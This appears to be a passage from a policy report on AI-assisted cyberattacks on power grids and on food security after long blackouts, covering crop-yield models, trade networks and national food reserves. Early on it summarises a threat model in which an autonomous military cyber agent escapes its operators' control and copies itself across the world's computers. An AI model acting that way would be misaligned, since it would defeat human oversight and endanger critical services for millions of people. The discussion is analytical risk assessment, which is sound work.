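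Defenders have the same AI models. Project Glasswing brought together 12 technology companies to find and repair flaws with Mythos before attackers exploit them. Amazon's cloud business says AI has cut the time its engineers spend analysing activity logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes. Utilities will benefit more slowly, because many run control systems that are decades old and hard to update. Lohn adds that human operators are currently an obstacle to attackers and help with recovery, so replacing them with AI could make a utility easier to attack and slower to repair.

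AI agents will therefore probably relieve the shortage of skilled people before they solve the problem of staying hidden. A state could provide the remaining planning and secrecy itself, but a criminal gang would find that much harder.

### The case for a credible path to catastrophe

Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University are more worried. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, they argue that autonomous cyberweapons could cause a catastrophe with technology only slightly better than that of 2025. A cyber agent that escaped its operators' control would not run out of fuel or ammunition, as a military robot soon would. It could copy itself onto computers around the world, and defenders would have to find every copy.

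Under the GovAI threat model, states would aim AI agents at electricity, water and fuel, because threatening these services gives a government leverage over its enemies. A small country might also use an agent as a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government. Fear of falling behind could lead states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

Dubber and Lazar accept that there is no public evidence of a fully autonomous weapon of this kind, and that running a large model across scattered computers would be slow. They consider the least developed stage of an attack to be the last, in which the agent decides for itself how to achieve its goal. They answer the objection that such agents would be too fragile by pointing out that the WannaCry and NotPetya programs had no intelligence and still did more than $14 billion of damage. They also note that thieves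 have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without being noticed promptly, in reply to the objection that defenders would notice huge models being copied.

NotPetya is good evidence that a program can spread further than its makers intended, but weaker evidence about blackouts. Scrambling a computer's disk works in much the same way at a shipping company and a drug company, but keeping a grid down for a week takes different actions at different sites, in response to what the operators do. Dubber and Lazar do not estimate how many sites an agent would have to disable, or for how long.

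They also set a different standard from GovAI's, defining catastrophic risks as events of low or unknown probability that would cause enormous losses, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the lower end of the scale. By that definition, a very unlikely attack can still be a credible path to catastrophe. GovAI does not rule out the $100 billion attack either.

Dubber and Lazar's strongest point is that engineers can't be sure a restored grid will stay up if copies of an agent survive somewhere in the network. That uncertainty could turn a one-day blackout into a longer one. They recommend dividing networks into separate sections and keeping manual controls.

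### States that hold back

GovAI points out that the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack. AI would make such an attack easier for them, but its effect on the risk is unclear, because fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside active conflict.

The imagined attacker in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* wants to be able to inflict billions of dollars of damage during a future crisis, but not so much that the United States would certainly retaliate. The public record is also consistent with restraint. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the country has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, although officials fear that intruders are already waiting inside. Axios notes that hackers linked to the Chinese government have had access to American critical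 infrastructure.

States may be more willing to attack power grids in wartime. The United States reportedly had a plan, called Nitro Zeus, to disable parts of Iran's power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed. Georgia Tech describes a blackout in Caracas in January 2026 that accompanied US military action and that people have attributed to a cyber operation.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) points out that terrorists have less to lose from retaliation than governments do. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that AI could make attacks harder to trace, which might tempt a state to attack if it expects to escape blame. An attack on a hundred utilities would have few plausible suspects today, but many more if AI gave dozens of groups the ability to carry it out.

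The experts Axios interviewed tended to think that accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Threats of retaliation cannot deter accidental escalation. A malfunctioning AI agent inside a utility might cause a blackout, but it seems unlikely to keep 100 million people without power for a week by mistake.

### A $10 billion threshold

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. GovAI considers the $100 billion grid attack a poor trigger for costly measures aimed at that scenario alone, because an AI system that enabled unskilled people to carry it out would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. GovAI thinks attacks causing $10 billion of damage look qualitatively easier and may provide more useful thresholds.

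The difference is clearer in hours and days. This table applies the $143 cost per person per day to blackouts of different sizes.

| People without power | Time to reach $10 billion | Time to reach $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 7 days | 70 days |
| 60 million | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100 million | 17 hours | 7 days |

A blackout affecting 100 million people would cause $10 billion in losses in about the time Spain took to restore its grid. An attacker who could set off a cascade on that scale might therefore cause that much loss without damaging a transformer or interfering with repairs. The table assumes that every hour costs the same, but a steelworks may suffer most of its loss in the first few hours, while a hospital may be in the greatest trouble days later, when its generator fuel runs out.

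Ordinary cybercrime could also add $100 billion a year to losses without any blackout. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the world's annual cybercrime damage at about $500 billion, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On the central estimate, a 20% increase would be enough. A company that watched only for a catastrophic grid attack could miss that increase, because it would consist of thousands of frauds and ransomware attacks, each causing far less than $10 billion in damage.

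## Models of harvests after a worldwide loss of industry

A week without electricity would do little harm to most crops in the field, but if power failed worldwide for more than a year, farmers would run out of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and harvests would stay small until factories reopened. Researchers use the term "global catastrophic infrastructure loss" for a lasting, worldwide failure of electricity and the industry that depends on it. Much of the modelling comes from people associated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an organisation that studies food supply after extreme disasters. Their main estimate is that yields of four staple crops would fall by 35 to 48% once stocks ran out. The models assume the failure has already happened, so they are not evidence that a cyberattack could cause one.

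### How the failure would reach a field

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) divides the disaster into two phases. During the first year, farmers use whatever fuel, fertiliser and pesticides remain in storage, and from the second year they have none.

Pumped irrigation has no stock to draw on, so it stops at once. Irrigated land makes up about 20% of the world's cultivated land and grows 40% of its food. The study removes only the irrigation that depends on electric or diesel pumps, because fields that get their water by gravity from a river or canal keep it.

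Nitrogen fertiliser lasts slightly longer. Factories normally make a little more than farmers use, and the study treats one year's surplus as the whole stock. That surplus is 14.5 million tonnes, so in the first year farmers can apply about 12% of the usual 118.8 million tonnes. The researchers found no figures for leftover pesticides, so they assumed a similar share.

Fuel is more plentiful. The study estimates the world's above-ground diesel stocks at the equivalent of 147 million tonnes of oil, while farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Farms would need about three-quarters of all the diesel to run tractors for the whole first year. The study leaves petrol for essential transport, but most heavy lorries burn diesel. If farms got only half of the diesel, they would run out after about eight months. The study also doesn't account for tractors breaking down while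 spare-parts factories are shut.

Manure becomes scarce too. The study assumes that people slaughter most livestock for food and keep only the cattle they need for farm work, one for every five hectares. Each animal produces about 40 kg of nitrogen a year, or 8 kg per hectare, while a modern cornfield often receives well over 100 kg per hectare. From the second year, farmers add no nitrogen other than this manure.

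### How the yield model works

Researchers can't test a worldwide loss of industry by experiment, so Moersdorf and colleagues compared places where farmers use many industrial supplies with places where they use few. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across at the equator and studied corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories and 61% of the protein in the human diet. For each cell they had the yield in about 2010, the amounts of nitrogen and pesticides, the share of land under irrigation, and an estimate of whether farmers used machinery. They also included temperature, moisture and soil, because a warm, wet field may yield more than a cold, dry one farmed the same way.

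They then fitted a generalised linear model, a type of regression, to each crop. The model assumes that yields follow a gamma distribution, which suits quantities that cannot be negative and are occasionally very large. In simplified form, it is:

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁ × nitrogen + β₂ × pesticides + β₃ × irrigation + β₄ × machinery + climate and soil terms

Each β measures how strongly yield changes with one input. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the yield, the effects multiply. For wheat, moving from the highest nitrogen use in the data to the lowest cuts the expected yield by 45%, and the same change in pesticide use cuts it by 39%. With both changes, a field would keep 0.55 × 0.61, or about 34%, of its yield. Few fields start with the highest use of either, so the average loss is much smaller.

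The most damaging single loss for corn is the loss of irrigation, which can reduce the yield by 40%. For soybeans it is the loss of machinery, which can reduce the yield by 36%.

The researchers fitted the model to 80% of the cells and tested it on the rest. Its McFadden's ρ², a measure of fit for which values between 0.2 and 0.4 are conventionally considered excellent, ranged from 0.32 for soybeans to 0.47 for corn. The model therefore describes differences between existing farms fairly well, but it is much less certain whether it can predict what happens to a single farm that suddenly loses its supplies.

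### Losses by crop and region

The study made its predictions by putting the reduced supplies for each phase into the fitted equations. The averages below give more weight to areas that produce more.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Soybeans do best at first because they take nitrogen from the air and hardly need fertiliser. Their losses almost triple in the second year, when the machinery stops. Rice suffers most of its loss in the first year, and its harvest falls only slightly further after that.

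North America and Oceania have the largest average losses, about 30% in the first year and 48% afterwards. Europe and South America lose about 25% and then 44%. In some intensively farmed regions, such as Central Europe, losses reach 75%.

Africa's average loss is about 26% over the two phases and differs little between them. Many African farmers already use little fertiliser and work without tractors, so losing industry would reduce their harvests less. But their yields are also low, so an African farm can still produce less grain per hectare after a small percentage loss than a European farm after a large one.

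Africa's smaller predicted losses may come partly from the model, which tends to overestimate yields where they are already very low. If a field now produces one tonne per hectare and the model predicts 1.2 tonnes after the disaster, the researchers record no change, because losing industry should not raise yields. But the true yield might fall to 0.8 tonnes. The researchers also had to leave out many African grid cells for lack of data on pesticides or machinery. Most African countries would plausibly lose less than Europe or North America, but how much less is uncertain.

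### A farmer who has never worked without a tractor

Apart from differences in climate and soil, the model in effect treats a German farm that has lost its fuel and fertiliser like an existing farm that never had them. But a farmer who has always worked with oxen has trained animals, suitable tools and years of practice, all of which the German farmer would have to acquire while trying to bring in a harvest.

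Seed supply could also be a problem, because most corn grows from hybrid seed, which specialised companies produce for high yields in a single year. If those companies stopped work, farmers would have to plant seed saved from their own crop, which may yield poorly, and there may not be enough traditional seed to replace the hybrids. Moersdorf and colleagues left out seed supply, crop varieties and farmers' knowledge because they lacked suitable global data. They think most of the missing factors would make the losses larger. Earlier research assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels and put the fall at 60%.

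There seem to be enough cattle to pull the ploughs, but few are used to the work and many are far from the fields where they would be needed. The world had 1.44 billion cattle in 2014. Ploughing its roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would take about 300 million, at one animal for every five hectares. Modern farmers breed cattle for meat and milk, so few of the animals have ever pulled a load.

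According to the model, using no pesticides would raise rice yields by more than 10%. The researchers found this surprising and suspect poor data. If pesticides do protect rice, the true loss is larger than the estimated 35%.

### From a smaller harvest to a smaller food supply

A 48% fall in yields need not mean that people have 48% less to eat, because they eat only part of what farmers grow. Emily Cassidy and colleagues at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2013 that 55% of the calories in the world's crops went directly to people, 36% to animals, and 9% to biofuel and other industrial uses. Only about 12% of the calories in animal feed came back as meat, milk and eggs. For every 100 calories of crops, people therefore got:

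55 + (36 × 0.12) ≈ 59 calories

If yields fall by 48% and farmers use the harvest as before, people get about 31 calories instead of 59. If people eat the whole harvest, they get 52, only 12% less than before the disaster. The table shows the same calculation for other yield losses, with no change in the area under crops.

| Fall in yields | Food available if crop uses stay the same | Food available if people eat the whole harvest |
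|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% of normal | 143% of normal |
| 37% | 63% | 106% |
| 48% | 52% | 88% |
| 60% | 40% | 67% |
| 75% | 25% | 42% |

On these figures, the world could lose about 41% of its harvest before people had less food than they get now. Cassidy's data come from around 2000, and biofuel production has grown much since then, so there may now be more crops to redirect to people. However, some of the harvest would be needed for seed, and some feed crops would need processing before people could eat them.

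The totals also depend on the assumption that food can reach whoever needs it. Countries that feed a large share of their crops to animals, such as the United States, have plenty they could redirect to people. India has much less, because its people already eat most of its crops directly. An Indian region that lost half its harvest would need grain from elsewhere.

Households could also waste less. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, put waste at about a third of food production in many developed countries. Halving it would let people there eat a quarter more, although a country without working fridges might waste more.

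Redirecting crops would also make stored food last much longer. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world's food reserves hold four to seven months of supply. These would cover a 48% shortfall for about eight to fifteen months, but a 12% shortfall for roughly three to five years.

### What happens to imports

Jehn and colleagues used the 2023 yield estimates to calculate how much food countries could still import. They built a network of the world's trade in wheat, rice, corn and soybeans from United Nations data for 2022. Each link is the amount one country sells to another, corrected for goods that pass through a third country. The model then cuts each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields fall.

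Most countries lose 20 to 30% of their wheat imports and a similar share of their rice imports. Soybean imports typically fall by 20 to 40%. Some African and European countries lose 40 to 60% of their wheat imports, so an African country could run short of bread even if its own harvest were fairly good.

The same study modelled a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, in which soot blocks sunlight and cools the Earth. The typical country's wheat yield falls by about as much as in the infrastructure scenario, but most countries lose at least half of their food imports. The cold does the most damage in the north, where several of the largest wheat exporters are. After a loss of infrastructure, by contrast, harvests shrink in nearly every country and most countries keep their usual trading partners.

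Exports would probably fall further than the model predicts, because governments tend to feed their own people first. For example, a hypothetical country that grows 100 units of wheat, eats 60 and exports 40 would probably cut its exports first if the harvest fell.

| Fall in yields | Exports if they fall by the same percentage | Exports if the country first keeps 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 20 |
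| 30% | 28 | 10 |
| 48% | 21 | 0 |

If yields fall by 30%, the government's choice raises importers' loss from 30% to 75%. Jehn and colleagues consider export bans likely and describe their results as the minimum change to expect.

The trade study also leaves out the loss of transport, although ships and ports need fuel and power. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that long-distance trade largely stops but that local deliveries of food, fuel and fertiliser continue. If they are right about trade, countries would lose nearly all their imports, and the figure of 20 to 30% would be far too low. Jehn and colleagues accept that lost transport could make an infrastructure failure more harmful than the nuclear war they modelled. They mention fitting ships with sails as a possible remedy, but such a fleet would take time to build.

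A smaller number of failures could also do serious damage if they hit the main exporting countries. When the researchers removed countries from the wheat network at random, trade became less stable slowly, but when they removed the most active exporters first, the network collapsed after they had taken out 10 to 20% of them. However, stopping all of a country's grain shipments would be much harder than removing the country from a computer model.

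### How food runs short as a blackout continues

Food can run short long before the next harvest if nobody can process or deliver it. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, modelled how this problem grows over time. Their system-dynamics model links the electricity grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce, and repeatedly updates each part according to the state of the others. For example, a fuel shortage may keep lorries off the road, and workers who cannot get food or transport may stop coming to work.

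The researchers checked the model against the 2019 Venezuelan blackouts, then applied it to two disasters in the United States. In the first, a cyberattack severely damages the grid and recovery takes a few weeks or months. Food consumption drops substantially, but the country could probably still provide everyone with enough calories if it shared the food fairly. In the second, the electrical pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion hits most of the mainland and recovery takes a year, which could lead to famine.

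The cyberattack in this study is much worse than the week-long blackout in GovAI's threat model, but the researchers do not predict that famine would be unavoidable. Sharing food fairly would be difficult, however, because a government would have to find, move and ration it while phones and payment systems were failing. In the 2025 attacks on food distributors, companies struggled to keep shelves full even though they had electricity and working lorries.

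Venezuela is a limited test of the model because its blackouts mostly lasted days and its economy was already in deep trouble. The comparison makes the model more believable for short failures but gives little evidence of how Americans would behave in the eighth month without power. People might leave the cities or organise local food supplies, and either would change the result.

### Emergency foods

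ALLFED's researchers have also looked for ways to replace the missing food. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews proposals for both nuclear winter and infrastructure collapse, which call for different foods. In a nuclear winter, crops lack sunlight and warmth, but factories in undamaged countries might still run. They could grow protein-rich microbes on natural gas, and converted paper mills and breweries could turn wood fibre into sugar.

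After a loss of infrastructure, crops still get sunlight but factories are shut, so simpler methods of producing food are more useful. Moersdorf and colleagues say a single community could crush edible leaves and separate the protein from the fibre. Seaweed may also help, because it can grow without elaborate equipment. The researchers expect most of the food to come from ordinary crops grown by older methods.

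An earlier paper, *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled*, concluded that non-industrial methods could feed everyone on Earth several times over. That is what might be possible, but a country would still need tools, instructions and people ready to start. Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025), in *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, give a lower estimate for a harsher disaster that combines an extreme nuclear winter with the loss of industry. They estimate that farmers using working animals could feed more than half of the world's population by the fourth year. Many people could starve before then unless stocks or other foods kept them alive.

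The first year after an infrastructure failure is therefore valuable because people can build wagons and hand tools, train animals and plan crop rotations that need less fertiliser while tractors still have fuel. They could also replace some of the lost energy by heating wood to produce a burnable gas. ALLFED lists a 2025 study on using modified cars to generate electricity from this gas for critical services. Such generators might run a clinic or a radio station, but they could not replace a national grid.

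Cuba has some real experience of such shortages, having lost its subsidised Soviet supplies of fuel and farm chemicals around 1990. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a country that showed resilience during them. But Cuba kept a working government and could still buy food abroad, which might be impossible in a worldwide failure.

That 2026 review of 152 documents also finds that the best preparations conflict. A country with advanced industry has more ways to prevent a collapse or repair the damage, but one with low-input farms would lose less if repairs failed. The review rates Australia and New Zealand among the best placed, provided they can keep trading. New Zealand also makes some of its own nitrogen fertiliser.

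### The failure that the models assume

Moersdorf and colleagues list four possible causes of a worldwide infrastructure loss: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, an extreme solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work. Their calculations don't include an attacker, human or AI, so the calculated yields would be the same whatever caused the power to fail.

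A year without electricity for the world's roughly 8 billion people would be about 2.9 trillion person-days, more than 4,000 times the total in GovAI's American scenario. To cause this, an attacker would need to break into grids with different equipment in nearly every country and then keep repair crews from restoring power for a year. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) considers even a large attack on the grid of the United States or one of its allies extremely difficult.

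Damage that lasts for a year usually involves broken equipment, such as large transformers, which Moersdorf and colleagues say take 12 to 24 months to make. A solar storm or nuclear electromagnetic pulse might destroy many transformers, but a hacker who only switches equipment off leaves them intact. Jehn and colleagues suggest in their 2026 review that engineers can run older grids by hand more easily than modern ones.

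Researchers disagree even about the physical causes. In the same review, estimates of the damage from an extreme solar storm range from a large but manageable disruption to a loss of 10 to 15% of the world economy. Moersdorf and colleagues say that a single nuclear explosion could affect the whole US mainland, while Michael Vermeer estimates that a strong electromagnetic pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. A weaker pulse might not keep factories closed for a year.

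A partial loss of industry could still be serious, because the harm can be disproportionate. The 2026 review gives the example of Japan in the Second World War, where destroying about 30% of industrial capacity led production to fall by around 80%. Japan was also under blockade, so the bombing was only part of the cause.

The studies support one another less than independent studies would. The trade study takes its yields directly from Moersdorf and colleagues, and David Denkenberger of ALLFED worked on both of those studies and on the electricity study. An independent team using detailed crop simulations could provide a better check than another study based on the same yield estimates.

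Denkenberger also co-wrote *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a wider field of study. The paper defines these failures as food shortages that begin quickly, last several years, reduce the global food supply by at least 5 to 10%, and overwhelm governments and private companies. It says that disruptions to trade and farm supplies could cut staple crop production by up to 40%. It also cites forecasts of a more than 10% chance this century for each of three other triggers: a large volcanic eruption, a nuclear war, and the collapse of a major Atlantic ocean current. It gives no such figure for a cyberattack.

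A shortage of 5 to 10% would not require a worldwide loss of industry. If a country that grew a fifth of the world's staple crops lost half its harvest, global production would fall by 10%. To cause that with a cyberattack, an attacker would have to keep farm supplies from reaching the fields for most of a growing season, and repeat this for several years to meet the full definition. On the figures above, other countries could make up for a 10% loss by feeding less grain to animals, as long as they did not ban exports.

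## Food stocks and manual operation: Finland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

Some countries keep food in reserve because they cannot count on buying grain abroad when other governments may ban exports. The Finnish state owns about nine months' supply of grain, and Swiss companies must hold three to four months' supply of several staple foods. The United Kingdom has no national food reserve. After a cyberattack, a reserve is useful only if people can mill, move and sell the food while the usual computers are down.

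### Nine months of grain, four months of rice

Finland held a six-month supply of grain until early 2023, when it bought about three months' more. According to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Procurement of additional grain for emergency stockpiles completed* (2023), the new grain was 64% oats and 36% wheat, and most of it would otherwise have been exported. The agency must keep enough grain for at least six months of normal human consumption, and only the government can decide to use the stockpile. The grain is stored in privately owned warehouses, whose locations are secret.

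The Swiss government decides what the country must store, but private companies own the goods. According to *Strategic stockpiling*, a guide from the Federal Office for National Economic Supply (FONES), about 280 companies held compulsory stocks of food, fuel, medicines and other goods at the end of 2025. The companies regularly sell the old stock through their normal channels and replace it. The authorities can release the goods in a severe nationwide shortage that the market cannot resolve. The table gives the figures for food from the same office's *Berichterstattung über die Aufsichtstätigkeit und die Garantiefonds der Pflichtlagerorganisationen* (2026).

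| Food | Target | Held at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread wheat | 4 months | 160,000 tonnes |
| Durum wheat, for pasta | 4 months | 20,000 tonnes |
| Rice | 4 months | 16,400 tonnes |
| Oils and fats | 4 months | 36,500 tonnes |
| Sugar | 3 months | 50,000 tonnes |
| Coffee | 3 months | 20,200 tonnes |

A month's supply of one food would feed people for much less than a month if they had nothing else to eat. If grain normally provides a third of people's calories, Finland's nine months of grain would meet everyone's full calorie needs for only three months. Switzerland's stocks of wheat, rice, sugar and oil contain roughly 1.1 trillion kilocalories, which nine million people eating 2,300 a day would finish in about seven weeks. Switzerland also holds 211,300 tonnes of wheat suitable for either people or animals. If people ate that too, the stocks would last about eleven weeks.

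Farms would normally still produce some food. Swiss farms meet about half of the country's food needs, according to the Canton of Geneva's *Emergency provisions and national economic supplies*. If they kept doing so and the stocks covered the other half, the stocks would last twenty-two weeks instead of eleven. The government once proposed extending the reserves to cover 12 months of reduced rations, but at the end of 2025 the targets were still three to four months.

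Britain relies on whatever food its companies hold. Angela Eagle, a minister of state, told Parliament in *Food Supply* (2026) that the country had no national food stockpile and no current plans to create one. British farms produce food worth about 60% of what the country eats. Shops keep little or no stock in back rooms because storage is expensive, although manufacturers and cold stores hold some, according to the National Audit Office's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026). The Agriculture Act 2020 may let ministers ask supermarkets how much they hold, but nobody has tested that power.

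### Britain's plans and its kitchen cupboards

In February 2025 a report for the National Preparedness Commission, a British body that studies resilience, recommended better advice on storing food. It also recommended that local councils lead food planning, according to Food Manufacture's *How prepared is Britain against food shocks?* (2025). In July the government published a food strategy and a resilience plan that both prioritised preparing for disruption.

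The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, found in September 2026 that much of the work had barely begun. After a 2023 exercise on a national power cut, officials had recommended a detailed emergency plan for food. The environment department decided in 2024 that this would cost too much for such an unlikely event, and began a more basic plan. Food companies have not seen the department's general plan for shortages, and only one of its seven food-related exercises since 2023 involved them. The department also has no power to tell supermarkets what to do in an emergency.

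On 22 October 2026 the UK government launched Be Ready, a campaign that asks households to keep three days of food and water, some cash, a torch and a radio. Security Minister Dan Jarvis said this matched the advice in many European countries, according to The National's *UK government advises stockpiling water and food* (2026). Switzerland advises keeping a week of food and nine litres of water per person, the same amount of water as Britain. Finland recommends 72 hours of supplies and is revising its guidance. In Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who heads the AI company Elicit, suggests two weeks of supplies and backup power costing $1,250 to $5,000. He thinks AI-powered attacks on essential services could plausibly come within a year, but has presented no evidence that they will.

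In a 2025 government survey, 66% of British respondents said they had about three days' worth of food that needed no cooking. But food alone may not be enough. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026*, 25% of people thought they could manage for a day or less if they lost power, gas and water at the same time, and another 41% for two or three days.

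Bottled water sales rose by 67% after the Be Ready campaign began, but the research company Worldpanel found that households were stocking up rather than panic buying (Ingham, 2026, *Bottled water sales up 67 per cent after Be Ready campaign launch*). Suppliers have time to replace food that households buy gradually in normal times, unlike food bought in a panic during a shortage.

Poorer households may be unable to afford emergency supplies. The think tank Verdant estimates that three days of food and water cost £12 to £20 per adult and that 3.1 million households cannot afford them, according to London Loves Business' *'Bordering on irresponsible' as government accused of abandoning millions*. Verdant estimates that paying for these households' supplies would cost £70 million. In a YouGov poll, 45% of parents with household incomes under £25,000 said they would struggle to buy the supplies,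 LBC's *Many families to find it difficult to stockpile for emergencies, poll finds* reports.

### From the grain store to the kitchen

In a hypothetical example, a country has plenty of grain, but a cyberattack has disrupted everything else. People cannot easily eat raw wheat. Mills need electricity to grind it, lorries need diesel to carry the flour, and shops need a way to take payment.

| Step | Share of normal capacity still working |
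|---|---|
| Grain in store | 100% |
| Mills | 40% |
| Lorries with fuel and drivers | 60% |
| Shops that can open and take payment | 30% |

People would get at most 30% of their usual flour, even if the grain reserve were doubled. If backup generators and cash allowed half the shops to open, people could get 40%, the most the mills could supply.

Finland plans a network of about 300 grocery shops and 120 fuel stations with backup power, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Acquisition of pilot shops for the TOIMIVA network continues*. The network is still at the pilot stage in one region, Kymenlaakso. Sweden is testing state-owned mobile generators for the food industry and considering mobile mills. Finland has about five months of oil products in stock, and Switzerland aims for four and a half months of petrol and diesel, but filling stations can't pump fuel without electricity.

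Swiss grain has a shorter distance to travel because milling companies store much of it themselves. But an attack on a mill's computers could also lock its stock records. The government has some protection because each contract specifies the amount, quality and location of the grain. Inspectors made more than 800 checks in 2025.

Missing records can stop food deliveries even when lorries and shops are working. According to an article on SciTechDaily, a warehouse may not release goods that the company's computers cannot identify. In the article's scenario, which it presents as a stress test rather than a prediction, digital records stop matching real stock within days of a failure, so people have to take over after about 72 hours. If that timing is right, a household with three days of food would run out at about the time warehouse staff began sorting pallets by hand.

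### Running shops, breweries and ships by hand

Manual operation has worked in all three parts of the food trade, though only in limited ways. In retail, French shops ran their fridges offline after the October 2026 attack, and British chains later did the same as a precaution. Both depended on local controls, because a fridge controlled entirely by a distant server would have been useless offline.

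The brewer Asahi restarted factories in 2025 while its staff were still taking orders on paper and by fax. To work this way, a company needs printed order forms, customers' telephone numbers and a list of what is in each warehouse. If the only copies are on locked computers, staff have to rebuild them from memory.

After the NotPetya cyberattack, Maersk's staff kept most of its cargo moving without their usual computers. An automated company may not have enough people to do that. Suppose a warehouse with 20 employees and a robotic system sends out 100,000 cases of food a day. If each employee can move 1,000 cases a day by hand, the warehouse can send out only 20,000 without the robots. It would need 80 more people to make up the difference, and they would have to know where everything was.

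Manual work can make a small food stock last much longer. If a computer failure stops all normal deliveries and a country has four days of food in its shops and warehouses, the food lasts four days. If manual deliveries replace 60% of normal supply, it lasts ten days, and if they replace 80%, it lasts twenty. These shares are plausible, since Asahi kept most of its sales by working manually. But Asahi and Maersk still had electricity, and most of their customers had working computers, so a whole country working by hand would probably do worse.

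Automation gradually removes this protection. Companies save money by employing fewer people and dropping unused paper procedures, and new staff do not learn to override a system that normally works. When ransomware struck JBS in 2021, its meat plants stopped even though the animals, workers and buildings were still there. A company can slow this loss by running a warehouse on paper for one shift a year, which would also show which lists are out of date.

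### Who would give the orders in the United States

Companies can improvise on their own for a while, but someone must decide which mills get diesel first. In *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber of CSIS, a Washington think tank, imagines a 2030 attack that cuts power and phones and leaves Americans unable to buy food. He finds several gaps in how the government would respond.

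The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would coordinate the response, but it has no clear authority to direct other departments. CISA and the departments would meet in an informal forum called a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Faulhaber wants the group to have a physical operations centre, since the attack might also disrupt the networks officials use to talk to each other. He also wants CISA or another lead agency to have more authority.

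Private companies own most of the infrastructure, and they have to cooperate only under a few regulations, contracts and emergency powers. Many keep attacks secret because they see no benefit in disclosing them or have agreed not to. Some of the industry groups that pass on warnings have lost funding and now charge for membership, which may exclude small firms.

Faulhaber's criticism is plausible because he bases it partly on the government's handling of smaller attacks, but he doesn't show how much a stronger CISA would speed recovery. Authority would not help much if officials lacked the facts, as when the players in RAND's exercise wanted to shut down dangerous machines but did not know which ones. All of his recommendations concern coordination, information and defensive tools, and none would add to food stocks.

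Norway has gone further than Britain or the United States. Its government can require companies to help in an emergency and pays for what it orders, such as larger food stocks.

### What the reserves cost and when countries use them

Finland released up to 15,000 tonnes of seed from its emergency stockpiles in 2022 after a poor harvest, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *State emergency stockpiles to release spring cereal and rape seeds for sowing* (2022). In September 2026 Switzerland began letting companies use up to 20% of its reserve of protein-rich animal feed because low water on the Rhine and Danube had delayed imports, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss farmers draw on fodder reserves*. Both releases helped farmers through a shortage of one product while the rest of the economy was working, so they are weak evidence that either country could feed its whole population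 during a cyberattack.

The Swiss food and feed stocks cost 61.4 million francs in 2025, or about 7 francs per inhabitant. Finland's agency has running costs of about €25 million a year and expects another €66 million in 2026 from a fee collected mainly on electricity, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding*. Together, these amounts come to about €16 per person, but they also pay for preparations in energy, transport and digital security.

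At the Swiss rate, a reserve for Britain's 69 million people would cost roughly £450 million a year, or about 0.3% of what households spend on food. Filling the stores initially would cost extra. Whether the reserve is worthwhile depends on how often the country would need it. The yearly chances in the table are invented, and the last column shows how large a loss the reserve would have to prevent each time it was needed in order to pay for itself.

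| Emergencies counted | Yearly chance | Loss the reserve must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven attack only | 0.2% | £225 billion |
| War, weather, disease and other causes only | 1% | £45 billion |
| All of them | 1.2% | £37.5 billion |

At these odds, the risk from AI alone would be a poor reason to build a reserve, and adding it to the other dangers strengthens the case only slightly. A government can therefore decide whether to build one without settling how likely an AI-driven attack is. Protection that works only against hackers, such as better passwords for fridges, is often much cheaper than a reserve, but the risk of hacking alone has to justify its cost.

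The British environment department has a reasonable argument for relying on the market. Companies kept the country supplied through Covid-19, the war in Ukraine and the cyberattacks of 2025, mostly without government help, because they could switch to other suppliers. The argument depends on other suppliers being available, as they were in all those cases. The department told the National Audit Office that it is less confident companies will cope unaided over the next five to ten years.

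Spare mills, extra drivers and staff who can do their jobs on paper would also help in any emergency, but a company that pays for them has higher costs than its rivals every year. Energy companies can pass such costs on. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has approved £70 billion of investment in the networks, partly to make them more resilient, and customers will pay for it through their bills. Britain regulates food companies for safety but not for resilience, so millers who keep a spare mill have to pay for it themselves.

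## Which losses count as catastrophic under laws, company rules and academic definitions

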